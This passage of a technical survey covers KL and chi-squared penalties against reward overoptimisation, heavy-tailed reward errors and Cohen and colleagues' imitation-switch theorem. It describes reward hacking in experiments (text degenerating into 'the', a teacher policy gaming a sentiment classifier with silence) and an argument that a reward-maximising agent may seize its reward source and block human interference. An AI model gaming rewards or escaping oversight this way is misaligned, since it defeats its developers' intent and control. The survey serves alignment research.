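The exponential formula multiplies probabilities by $e^{U/\beta} = e^{V/\beta}\,e^{X/\beta}$, and because $V$ and $X$ are independent, the two factors act separately. The distribution of $V$ changes exactly as it would if the reward had no error. For example, let $V$ and $X$ be normal with standard deviations of 2 and 1. At β = 0.5, the optimal policy raises the average utility by 8 and the average error by 2, with a KL divergence of 10 nats. Four fifths of the extra reward is utility, and this share is the same at every β. The argument works at every β only if the tails are lighter than any exponential, as normal tails are. Otherwise the average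 of $e^{U/\beta}$ becomes infinite once β is small enough.

Tails also matter without a KL penalty. Suppose we instead keep only the reference model's answers with a reward of at least $t$ and choose among them at random. This is a quantilizer whose $q$ is the probability that an answer from the reference model reaches $t$, and $q$ goes to 0 as $t$ rises. Kwa and colleagues show that if the error is independent of the utility and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average utility of the chosen answers returns to the reference model's average as $t$ goes to infinity. If the error's tail is light enough, the average utility grows without limit.

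With the $1/t^2$ tail and a threshold of 1,000, an answer with utility 2 needs an error above 998 to pass, and an answer with utility −2 needs one above 1,002. The first is only 0.8% more likely to pass, so selection barely favours the better answer. If the error were standard normal and the threshold were 10, the better answer would be more than $10^{17}$ times as likely to pass.

Heavy-tailed errors are therefore a problem for quantilizers too, though in a different way. The cost bound still holds at any fixed $q$, but a designer who keeps lowering $q$ looking for better answers will eventually select almost entirely for error.

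Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-$n$ sampling with $n$ from 1 to 65,536. Utilities had a standard deviation of 2, and in most cases errors had a standard deviation of 1. With normal errors, the average utility of the selected sample kept rising as $n$ grew. In five of six cases with moderately heavy-tailed errors, it began to fall at an $n$ of around 100 or 1,000, and in the sixth it fell only near the end of the range. With errors from the Lévy distribution, whose tail is so heavy that its average is infinite, utility never rose noticeably above zero.

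Independence is a strong assumption, and obvious ways to weaken it fail. In one counterexample, the utility is standard normal. The error is normal with variance 4 when the utility lies between −1 and 1, and the error is zero otherwise. It averages zero at every level of utility and has light tails. But the highest scores come almost entirely from middling answers with large positive errors, so stricter selection cannot raise the average utility without limit. Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0. It should be 1, because selection still favours the best of the middling answers, but the average utility is bounded either way.

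### Measurements of reward models

The risk to real training depends on how heavy the tails of real reward models are. In 2024, Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of two reward models, Starling 7B-alpha and an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. They scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens written by the chatbot Llama 2 7B-chat.

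The Pythia model's scores on random text looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores on Llama's text. Starling's scores on random text were ambiguous, with an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. The Llama text is the more relevant test because nobody uses a random token generator as a reference model.

Samples contain few extreme values, so the researchers also searched directly for high-scoring sequences, using a method developed for finding adversarial text. The best sequence scored 2.24, against an average of about −0.33 for Llama's own text, and its log probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that gave this sequence 1% of the time would raise the average reward by about 0.026, with a KL divergence from Llama of 13.35 nats. A quantilizer with the same divergence could draw from the top-scoring one in 630,000 of Llama's ordinary answers. Catastrophic Goodhart requires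 answers whose rewards are large compared with their negative log probability, and the search found none close to that.

These results are consistent with light tails but cannot rule out heavy ones. A sample of 16,000 is too small to reveal much about events that happen once in a million answers, and the search covered a tiny part of the possible text. The experiments also measured the reward, not the error. Kwa and colleagues argue that a light-tailed reward strongly suggests a light-tailed error, because the reward is the sum of the error and the true utility, and a heavy tail in the error would have to be cancelled by a heavy tail in the utility.

 

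Zhang and colleagues cite these measurements as an example of heavy-tailed reward scores, although the measurements suggest the scores are not heavy-tailed. In their own experiments, they either gave the reward a heavy tail artificially or attacked it with chosen tokens. In both settings, penalties based on higher-order Rényi divergences kept the reward's upper tail smaller than the KL penalty did. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* plots the scores that four reward models gave to one model's answers to a single maths problem, but does not fit a tail to them.

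### Which policy training finds

The theorem proves that bad policies exist but does not show that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues doubt that training with an ordinary penalty would drive the KL divergence to zero. They think the reward and the divergence would more likely both keep growing, which might let the true utility grow too.

They worry more about capping the divergence, or adjusting the penalty to hold it at a target. If a policy can change the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward, and how extreme each exploit is, it can make the exploits more extreme with little extra divergence. Once the exploits supply most of the reward, giving up quality loses far less reward than exploiting less often, so training uses the allowed divergence for exploits.

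Researchers deliberately produced a failure like this in a 1-billion-parameter model trained with PPO. They treated a reward model's score as the true utility and added a heavy-tailed error, based on how often the word "the" appeared, to form the proxy reward. The software adjusted the KL penalty towards a target of 0.5. Midway through training, the text was still reasonable but used "the" more than usual. Later it consisted largely of that word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. The researchers note that the result depends on the settings and that clipping the reward would have prevented it.

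Kwa and colleagues found light-tailed errors in the open reward models they tested. If such errors were independent of utility, optimising against a reward model would not lower true utility, but Leo Gao and colleagues had found in 2023 that it eventually does with small reward models. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors depend on utility. Another possibility is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

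Results in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* favour dependence. One of the paper's four reward models is also an OpenAssistant model based on Pythia 1.4B. Using that model's scores to choose the best of 8,192 answers from the language model Mistral-7B lowered accuracy on grade-school maths by 12%, relative to taking a single answer. Evidently a reward model can look light-tailed and still lead to worse answers under strong optimisation.

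### Bounded rewards and ratio caps

The simplest remedy is to bound the reward. If we clip the reward in the $1/t^2$ example at 100, raising its average by 50 requires nearly 4 nats of KL divergence, whereas raising it by 200 without clipping required almost none. The bound has to apply to each answer's reward. Bounding a function of the average reward makes things worse, because a policy can reach that function's maximum through rare exploits and can then improve its objective only by reducing the divergence to zero.

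Clipping also discards information. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an AI system that trades stocks. Its actual profits are heavy-tailed, and with clipped rewards it would receive the same reward for a large loss as for a ruinous one. Clipping does less damage when the extreme scores are mostly error. Researchers who train agents on Atari games have long clipped changes in score to between −1 and 1. But a bounded reward can still be wrong within its range, and a KL penalty can fail there for reasons other than heavy tails.

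Capping the probability ratio works without changing the reward. With the $1/t^2$ tail and a cap of 10, the best policy draws only from the top tenth of answers, which raises the average error from 2 to about 6.3. The policies in the table above had far smaller KL divergences than this one but ratios of a million or more, so the cap excludes all of them. The cap works only if the average error is finite, which rules out extreme cases such as the Lévy distribution.

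### Chi-squared penalties

The chi-squared divergence lies between these two limits, and its guarantee stops holding exactly at the $1/t^2$ tail. Each policy in the table has a chi-squared divergence of about 10,000, so raising the threshold no longer reduces the divergence needed for the same gain. But the average squared error is infinite, so a policy can reduce the divergence by spreading the gain over many ranges of reward. If each of $n$ widely separated ranges contributes $200/n$ to the gain, each adds about $(100/n)^2$ to the divergence, for a total of about $10{,}000/n$. With enough ranges this total is as small as we like, although the rewards involved become extremely large.

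Any Rényi order α above 2 gives a finite limit for this tail. By Hölder's inequality, the limit at order α requires a finite average of the error raised to the power $\alpha/(\alpha-1)$. That power is below 2 when α is above 2, so this average is finite here. Zhang and colleagues prove guarantees for a milder family of heavy tails, in which the chance of exceeding $t$ falls like $e^{-t^\theta}$ with θ between 0 and 1, so all powers of the error have finite averages. They also show that the reward from best-of-$n$ sampling grows at most on the order of $(\log n)^{1/\theta}$.

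Much of the work on chi-squared penalties assumes bounded rewards and addresses a different weakness, which is that a reward model is least reliable on answers missing from its training data. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, modify direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy directly on pairs of answers, one preferred to the other, with no separate reward model. DPO rearranges the exponential formula to give each answer's reward as β times the logarithm of its probability ratio ρ, plus a constant. They replace $\log \rho$ with $\rho + \log \rho$.

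This small change corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. The method keeps the KL term because a pure chi-squared penalty can set an answer's probability to zero, which makes it impossible to recover the answer's reward from the ratio. If rewards run from 0 to $R$, the ratio under the optimal policy is at most about $1 + R/\beta$. For $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, this limit is 11, compared with about 22,000 under the KL penalty alone.

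In an example from Huang and colleagues, with its parameter set to 10, the reference model gives a safe answer (true reward 0.5) 50% of the time, a good one (reward 1) 5%, a bad one (reward 0) 5% and a useless one (reward 0) 40%. By chance, the preference data include neither the good answer nor the bad one, and the learned reward confuses the two. At β = 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum gives the bad answer 94% of the time, and its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference model. The mixed penalty gives the bad answer 26% of the time and the safe one 72%, for an average true reward of 0.36. A larger β raises the true reward under the KL penalty, but only to about 0.335. Huang and colleagues show that the gap between the methods matters more as the unseen answers become rarer.

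They also prove that their method does nearly as well as any policy whose answers the preference data cover well. DPO has no such guarantee. In a test on summarising Reddit posts, they trained a 1-billion-parameter model by both methods and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline:

| β | Passes through the data | Win rate with the mixed penalty | Win rate with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
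| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

A bad setting does much less harm under the mixed penalty. But the same β restrains the policy more under the mixed penalty, which kept the policy closer to the reference model in KL divergence too. The difference between the methods at their best settings is within the noise, so a developer who tunes DPO carefully may gain little by switching.

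*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* applies a chi-squared penalty without any training. Its method, inference-time pessimism, draws many answers from the reference model and uses their scores to compute a threshold. It then accepts an answer with a probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. Drawing more answers brings the result closer to the optimal chi-squared policy, whereas in best-of-$n$ sampling it strengthens the optimisation. Simulating the KL-penalised optimum in the same way could take on the order of $e^{R/\beta}$ samples, while the chi-squared version needs roughly $R/\beta$.

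Best-of-$n$ with the OpenAssistant reward model lowered Mistral-7B's accuracy by 12%, while inference-time pessimism with the same reward model raised it by 4%. With the strongest reward model, pessimism raised accuracy by 53% and best-of-8,192 raised it by 64%. Caution therefore helps when the reward model is bad but reduces the gain when it is good. These comparisons somewhat favour pessimism, since they use its best β but a fixed number of samples for best-of-$n$.

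### Penalising the states an agent reaches

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) uses a chi-squared penalty to compare the occupancy measures of two policies. A policy's occupancy measure is how often it ends up in each situation and takes each action there. By contrast, a KL penalty normally compares the actions that two policies would take in the same situation.

The difference matters in long tasks. In a simulation of a diabetic patient, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step eventually took the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that, in general, almost every penalty based only on actions fails to guarantee a minimum true reward.

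Their own guarantee depends on the correlation $r$ between the proxy and the true reward over the reference policy's behaviour. Measure both rewards in standard deviations, and write $\Delta U$ and $\Delta V$ for the trained policy's gains over the reference policy. Then

$$\Delta V \;\ge\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\Delta U - \sqrt{(1 - r^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

This holds because the proxy is $r$ times the true reward plus $\sqrt{1-r^2}$ times a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the remainder can rise by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2}$, and the rest of the proxy gain must come from the true reward. For example, if $r$ is 0.8 and $\chi^2$ is 1, a proxy gain of more than 0.6 guarantees some true improvement. The proxy gain can't exceed 1, so the largest true gain the formula can guarantee is 0.5.

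This formula is unusually practical, because a developer who can estimate $r$ can check the right-hand side during training. But it uses standard deviations, which are infinite for a $1/t^2$ tail, so it gives no protection in that example. Kwa and colleagues point out that switching to occupancy measures while keeping KL divergence would not help with heavy tails either.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in the glucose simulation, traffic control, pandemic policy, RLHF, and a small grid world in which a robot waters tomatoes. The table shows the median true reward over five runs, using the best penalty weight for each method. Higher is better. The traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

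| Method | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Tomatoes | RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
| KL, actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared, actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL, states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared, states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

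Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose simulation, penalties on actions did not improve on the reference policy, while penalties on states and actions removed about a third of the loss. Replacing KL with chi-squared made less difference, except in the tomato world. The best penalty weights were chosen by comparing true rewards, which a developer could not do outside a simulation.

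The two RLHF results differ by less than the spread between runs. The "true" reward there was itself only a larger reward model, and Laidlaw and colleagues found that enough optimisation could exploit it too. RLHF has no separate results for states because a chatbot that gives one answer to one prompt takes a single action, so the two kinds of penalty are equivalent. Laidlaw and colleagues expected the penalties to diverge once developers trained language models as agents that use tools or hold long conversations, because a small change in each action could lead an agent into situations that the reference model would hardly ever reach.

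## Reference models that only approximate a trusted human

The guarantees discussed so far are all relative to the reference model or base distribution. A developer can assume in theory that this distribution is safe, but in practice has to use a model of human text, and such a model may do things that no careful person would.

Web text includes scams, propaganda and stories about murderous machines, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would not be a trusted policy. Fine-tuning on careful demonstrations helps, but the model still has to extrapolate to every prompt they don't cover.

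If developers use the model from each round of training as the reference for the next, the policy can move even further from the people it first imitated. Its KL divergence from the original reference can exceed the sum of the divergences in each round. For example, suppose the original reference model produces a harmful behaviour one time in a million. A policy can raise this to about 9.5% of the time with a divergence of only 1 nat. If that policy becomes the new reference, a second round can raise the figure to about 68% with another nat of divergence. The final policy is then about 8.8 nats from the original reference.

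### The trouble with a close imitation

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen and colleagues ask what happens when the reference model imitates a trusted policy extremely well but imperfectly. The trusted people only need to reliably avoid the particular outcomes the designer is worried about, not be good in every respect.

In a simple example with a coin, the trusted policy never shows heads and the reference model shows heads 1% of the time. By the standard of predictive training, the reference model is an excellent imitation. A trained policy identical to the reference model has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the trusted policy, because it sometimes shows heads. The divergence from the trusted policy would still be infinite if both showed heads only one time in a million. Reward training can also make heads much more common, since a policy that shows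 heads half the time has a divergence of only 1.6 nats from the 1% reference model.

A Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of many hypotheses about the human, weighted by how plausible each one is. If the correct hypothesis starts with weight $w$, the average gives every sequence of actions at least $w$ times the probability that the human gives it. The divergence of the human from the imitator, which predictive training minimises, is therefore at most $\ln(1/w)$ over the whole sequence, however long it is. This bound ensures that the imitator gives enough probability to what the human does, but it does little to restrict which other actions the imitator treats as possible.

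### A cheap switch after an unprecedented event

The main theorem uses Solomonoff induction, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s. Its hypotheses are all the computer programs that output predictions. A program $\ell$ bits long has a prior weight of $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler hypotheses get more weight. No computer can run it exactly. In Cohen and colleagues' setting, trusted humans take the first $k$ actions and the imitator predicts how they would continue. An agent then tries to maximise a proxy utility between 0 and 1, with a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over all its remaining actions.

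Let $E$ be an event that has never happened before and now happens for the first time. Take any program that predicts the human, and alter it so that it makes the same predictions until $E$ happens, then searches for a policy with near-maximal utility and predicts that the human will follow it. The alteration makes the program longer by at most

$$\Delta = K(U) + K(E) + K(v\,\xi(x)) + d \text{ bits}.$$

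Here $K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the proxy utility, $v$ is the search's target utility, and $\xi(x)$ is the probability the imitator assigned to the history so far. The product $v\,\xi(x)$ determines when the search stops. The constant $d$ covers the code for the search and a few "if" statements.

The altered program's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times that of the original. Until $E$ happens, the two programs make exactly the same predictions, so human data cannot change the ratio between their weights. The same is true of every program that predicts the human. When $E$ happens, the altered programs therefore hold at least a fraction $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight. Writing $\pi^*$ for the near-optimal policy, we get

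$$\xi(a) \;\ge\; 2^{-\Delta}\,\pi^*(a)$$

for every later sequence of actions $a$. The logarithm of the probability ratio never exceeds $\Delta \ln 2$, so neither does the KL divergence. (The theorem as printed divides by $\log 2$ instead of multiplying, which gives a looser bound.)

If $\Delta$ is 20 bits, the agent can switch to near-optimal behaviour for the rest of its life, however long that is, with a total KL divergence of about 14 nats. If $\Delta$ is 100 bits, the total is about 69 nats. The bound does not depend on how the demonstrators behaved. Even if they would never act this way, the imitator has no data on what they do after $E$ and cannot rule out a simple change in their behaviour. The agent can also behave exactly like the imitator until $E$ happens, which adds no KL divergence and leaves the full KL allowance for the switch.

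The theorem does not show that the near-optimal policy is harmful, so Cohen and colleagues argue for that separately. If the proxy utility is a sum of rewards, the agent's surest way to get nearly all of it over a long life may be to take control of whatever issues the rewards and stop people from interfering. Someone who thinks the reward is hard to tamper with, or that the agent is too weak to try, can accept the theorem without being alarmed.

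This is consistent with Cohen and Hutter's view that imitation by itself is probably safe. If the imitator gives the switch a probability of $2^{-20}$, an agent that only imitates will make it about one time in a million. Reward training is dangerous because it searches for such unlikely behaviours and makes them common.

### Bounded utility and other divergences

In this failure, the agent exploits the imitator's uncertainty about people rather than the heavy-tailed errors of catastrophic Goodhart. Utility never exceeds 1 here, so there are no extreme scores to exploit and clipping the reward would not help.

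If the agent's utility is bounded, a large enough β can discourage the switch. At β = 0.1, a switch that adds 14 nats to the KL divergence incurs a penalty of 1.4, which is more than the agent could gain if its total utility is at most 1. But the penalty applies only once, while the benefit may continue. If the agent can gain up to 1 on each of 1,000 tasks, a penalty of 1.4 is too small to discourage the switch.

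Capping the probability ratio does not remove the problem either. The inequality above holds for every sequence of actions, so it limits the largest ratio as well as its average logarithm. A ratio cap of $2^\Delta$ therefore permits the switch. But as with other rare events, a tighter ratio cap restrains the switch much better than a KL budget of the same size.

Some other measures are worse than KL divergence. Cohen and colleagues prove that if a designer caps the total variation distance from the reference policy, only actions that maximise the proxy utility become more likely, even when the reference is the trusted policy itself. A percentage point of probability taken from ordinary actions counts the same towards the cap wherever it goes, so the agent moves it all to the highest-scoring action, even if no human would ever take that action. KL divergence would be infinite if the agent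 gave any probability to an action that no human would ever take. Cohen and colleagues therefore think KL divergence is a reasonable measure and that the problem is the reference model.

### Why more human data hardly helps

The number of demonstrations does not appear in the bound, so although more demonstrations should give a better imitator, the bound does not show that they make a larger KL budget safe. The main change as the history gets longer is that more of the simple events have already happened, so an unprecedented event takes more bits to describe.

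The complexity of the simplest event still to come grows very slowly. Time provides an endless supply of new events, because "the time is now step $T$" is true only once, and some of these events have short descriptions. Most numbers around ten million need about 23 bits to specify, but ten million itself can be described more briefly as $10^7$, so an agent at step 9,483,217 can simply wait for that step. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the time and the logarithm of that logarithm.

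They compare the simplest new thing that happened to you in the past month with the simplest new thing that happened in your second month of life. They also point out that self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

The proof lets the agent wait any length of time, which weakens the result for a system that runs for a limited time. After step ten million, the next step number that is as easy to describe may be a hundred million, and the agent may have been retired by then. The real world has many other sources of simple new events, but the theorem doesn't bound how soon one will occur.

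### A teacher that stopped talking

Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model, the base version of Mixtral 8x7B. They set up a written conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral wrote the student's lines, and a policy trained by reinforcement learning wrote the teacher's. Mixtral also served as the reference model for the teacher. A classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as its reward. A conversation ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

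The researchers first tried a fixed KL penalty on each token, but couldn't find a weight that worked. Either the teacher found a high-scoring strategy and the penalty became negligible, or the penalty was so strong that the teacher learned nothing. They then built the limit into the policy. At each token, the software mixed the trained network's probabilities with Mixtral's so that the divergence matched a chosen share of the conversation's remaining KL budget. They trained three teachers with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the 10-nat teachers because it had learned too little.

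The teachers learned to give empty replies, because the student then tended to reply with nothing as well, and the classifier gave an empty reply a neutral score of 0.5. Each empty exchange took so few tokens that many fitted into one conversation, and together they earned more reward than a few warm replies. With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher used much of it early on to start this pattern. Mixtral then predicted more silence, so continuing added very little KL divergence. The teacher later used another part of the budget to switch once from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more empty exchanges. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change in spacing, and the teacher only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation silent.

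When GPT-3.5-turbo compared pairs of transcripts, the teacher with less reward training usually won. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the teacher with the larger budget, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against Mixtral | 11.3% ± 3.6 | 4.0% ± 2.2 |
| 10 nats against Mixtral | 15.3% ± 4.1 | 29.0% ± 5.1 |
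| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% ± 4.3 | 14.3% ± 4.0 |

The researchers then retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens without raising the budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. This did not make the teachers behave more like Mixtral. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers should watch the total divergence over an episode rather than the average per token. This matters for agents on long tasks, where the average can be low despite one decisive change near the beginning.

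They also argue that the teacher had moved further from real human conversation than from Mixtral. A behaviour that a policy can adopt completely for 10 nats must have a probability of at least $e^{-10}$, or one in 22,000, under the reference model. They think it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in the training data has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing when a student speaks, but nobody checked. The web contains blank forms and badly copied transcripts, and Mixtral may have predicted them accurately. In that case, the fault would be in the training text and not in Mixtral's imitation of it, although a developer who relied on the penalty would be no better off.

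The experiment supports only part of the theory. It shows that reward training can push an imitator into a simple behaviour that is unlikely at first but adds little KL penalty once it has started. But the theorem relies on "do whatever scores best" having a short description, even when the resulting plan is elaborate. Silence is easy to describe whatever its score, so the experiment did not test whether a language model gives noticeable probability to a complicated plan just because the plan is optimal. It also didn't involve a switch triggered by an unprecedented event, and Mixtral is not a Bayesian imitator. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that both the model and the training were too weak to test the theory directly.

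### An imitator that asks for help

Their remedy is to change the reference model. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, had already designed an imitator to underestimate the probability of every action. It ranks its hypotheses about the human by their current weight and keeps a hypothesis if its weight is at least a fraction α of the combined weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. (This α is unrelated to the order of a Rényi divergence.) It then assigns each action the lowest probability that any remaining hypothesis gives it.

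| | Weight | Left | Right | Exploit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypothesis 1 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 2 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Hypothesis 3 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Ordinary Bayesian average | | 0.63 | 0.33 | 0.04 |
| Lowest probability | | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0 |

The Bayesian average gives the exploit a probability of 4%, which reward training could amplify. The cautious imitator gives it zero, because two plausible hypotheses about the human assign it zero probability. The probabilities in the bottom row add up to only 0.8, so the imitator defers to the human the other 20% of the time.

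The safety proof is very short. Let $\nu$ be the cautious imitator and $\mu$ the human. If the correct hypothesis is among those that the imitator keeps, then $\nu(a) \le \mu(a)$ for every action $a$, since the lowest of several numbers cannot exceed any one of them. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for any policy π,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \nu) \;\ge\; D_{\text{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \mu).$$

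A policy that stays within a KL budget relative to this imitator therefore stays within the same budget relative to the human, and it can't do anything the human would never do. The same inequality works for quantilizers, because a policy that never exceeds $1/q$ times the cautious imitator's probabilities never exceeds $1/q$ times the human's. The quantilizer's original cost bound would then hold without assuming that the imitation is perfect.

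A KL budget still has its usual weakness for rare events, so the remedy gives full protection only against things the human never does.

### What the caution costs

The designer must choose α without knowing how much weight the correct hypothesis starts with. If that weight is $w$, the imitator keeps the correct hypothesis at every step with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$. For this bound to reach 99% when $w$ is one in a million, α must be $10^{-8}$ or less. The proof also assumes that the correct hypothesis is on the list. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda admit that this is often unrealistic, because no computer model of a person is exactly right.

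A smaller α keeps more hypotheses, which leads to more disagreement and more requests for help. The requests do become rarer over time. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, the expected total of $\theta_t^3$ over all time is at most

$$\frac{A}{\alpha^3}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

With two actions and the values above, this limit is about $5 \times 10^{31}$, which is too large to be reassuring. The imitator did much better in a small simulation, where it stood in for a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients. It had about half a million hypotheses about how the agent chooses. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of the 20 runs.

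An agent that uses this imitator as its reference must also be able to stop. When the imitator's probabilities add up to only 0.8, any policy that always acts has a divergence of at least $\ln(1/0.8)$, about 0.22 nats. About 45 such steps would reach a budget of 10 nats even if the agent did nothing unusual. Cohen and colleagues therefore let the agent decline to act and ask a person, and suggest giving interrupted tasks no utility so that the agent acts whenever it can.

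Michael Cohen presented the imitator to other alignment researchers in a forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021). In the discussion, Paul Christiano worried about treacherous hypotheses, which predict the human correctly until a critical moment and then predict something disastrous. The imitator would be safe while the correct hypothesis was still on the list, but it might have to request help every time a treacherous hypothesis made a disastrous prediction. Christiano thought the correct hypothesis might easily take 100 more bits to specify than a treacherous one, which would make its starting weight $2^{100}$ times smaller. If the number of requests grew in proportion to that ratio, the method would be unworkable.

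Cohen expected the correct hypothesis to be simpler, since a treacherous one must compute both what the human would do and when to depart from it. Christiano replied that part of a program is not always simpler than the whole, since a short program can generate a longer one and run it. Vanessa Kosoy, another researcher in the discussion, sketched a rule that needs fewer requests when the human's behaviour is deterministic. Christiano accepted that it solved this part of the problem, but still thought the ratio could be enormous. He also pointed out that efficient learning methods tend to run one hypothesis at a time, so consulting many would make every decision require more computation.

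Nobody knows how to build a good approximation of this imitator from language models. An obvious approach is to train several models and take the lowest probability any of them gives. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all plausible hypotheses.

### Ideal induction and trained networks

A natural objection to the theorem is that language models are not Solomonoff inductors. Cohen and colleagues answer that Solomonoff induction is only a formal version of very careful and open-minded reasoning, so its problems should worry people whose models are becoming more careful and open-minded. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) supports the comparison by proving that only a predictor with built-in information about the data can beat a version of Solomonoff induction.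 It also presents preliminary evidence that this version is a reasonable idealisation of modern AI. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) takes the opposite view.

Even if the comparison is broadly right, it may not be precise enough. In the discussion under *The AIXI perspective on AI Safety*, a supporter of such theories concedes that their results hold for real systems only asymptotically, at best. The theorem depends on a fixed number of bits. The KL budgets in the Mixtral experiment are large enough to allow the switch if a network needs 20 bits to represent it. If the network needs 2,000 bits, the switch requires about 1,400 nats, and a budget of 10 or 20 nats would be a serious obstacle.

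Solomonoff induction also ignores how long a program takes to run. In the proof, the altered programs search through possible policies until they find a nearly optimal one. The instructions for this are short, but the search could take longer than the age of the universe. A neural network does a limited amount of computation for each token, so it can't give extra probability to a plan it cannot find. The Mixtral experiment did not test this step. The theorem is therefore better evidence about simple behaviours that a network can already carry out, such as silence or repetition, than about brilliant plans. The difference should shrink as models get better at planning.

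Critics have also questioned whether advanced AI will resemble the ideal agent. AIXI Labs, a safety organisation announced in 2026, is named after AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that plans with Solomonoff induction. It hopes to adapt cautious agents like Cohen's to systems based on language models. One commenter on the announcement saw little reason to believe that current training methods lead towards AIXI. The commenter argued that developers use short episodes and fairly secure reward channels because these make the reward an effective signal of what they want, and that they will continue for as long as this works. AIXI Labs itself says it is unsure how closely real agents approach the ideal. If the commenter is right, short episodes would also limit the harm from a switch, because the agent would have to gain from it overall within one episode.

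### Penalising summaries

In a discussion of the paper by Cohen, Hutter and colleagues on the forum LessWrong, one reader argued that if an agent can extrapolate its past rewards to a new situation, it can probably extrapolate normal human behaviour too. The reply was that rewards extend further, because a person can sensibly reward an agent for winning at chess or curing malaria even if the steps it takes are nothing like what that person would do. This is a fair point about usefulness, but it is also why there is a danger. The agent may be confident about what earns reward in situations where nobody knows what a human would do.

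Another suggestion was to apply the KL penalty at several scales, so that an answer has to look normal both token by token and in a high-level summary. A conversation in which the teacher never speaks would have a very odd summary, even if each silent turn adds little to the token-level penalty. Researchers have used a similar idea to protect image classifiers from small, deliberate distortions.

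Summarising the outputs of the policy and the reference model with the same procedure merges many texts into each summary, and merging outcomes never increases KL divergence. A policy within 10 nats of the reference model on the full text is therefore also within 10 nats on the summaries, so applying the same budget to both would achieve nothing. A developer could instead set a much tighter limit for the summaries, perhaps half a nat, and leave the policy free to change its wording. This would restrict behaviour like the teacher's, but it would also prevent improvements that show up in a summary, and the reference model would still be only an imitation. The discussion included no test of the idea.

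### Later proposals

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 develop the idea of stopping or asking when a model is unsure. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) designs an agent for settings where some mistakes cannot be undone. The agent compares its situation with those it has met before, and asks a mentor for help when none is similar enough. Under standard assumptions, it performs nearly as well as the mentor and needs less help over time. However, the method requires a good measure of similarity, which is hard to define for something as varied as text.

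*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) comes closer to addressing the problem of unprecedented events. Its agent optimises a reward but returns control to a trusted mentor when its uncertainty makes optimising look risky. The paper proves that, while optimising, the agent will not cause any given simple event until a mentor has caused it. This guarantee is useful because simple new events keep the KL penalty for the switch small in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but it doesn't cover new events that the agent had no part in. The agent relies on a universal prior similar to Solomonoff's, and the paper leaves computable versions to future work.

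A more practical method uses several existing models. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, assume that at least $s$ out of $k$ models are safe, without knowing which ones. Their algorithm picks a model at random, draws an answer from it, and calculates how likely that answer is under every model. It accepts the answer with probability

$$\frac{\text{average of the } s \text{ lowest probabilities}}{\text{average of all } k \text{ probabilities}}.$$

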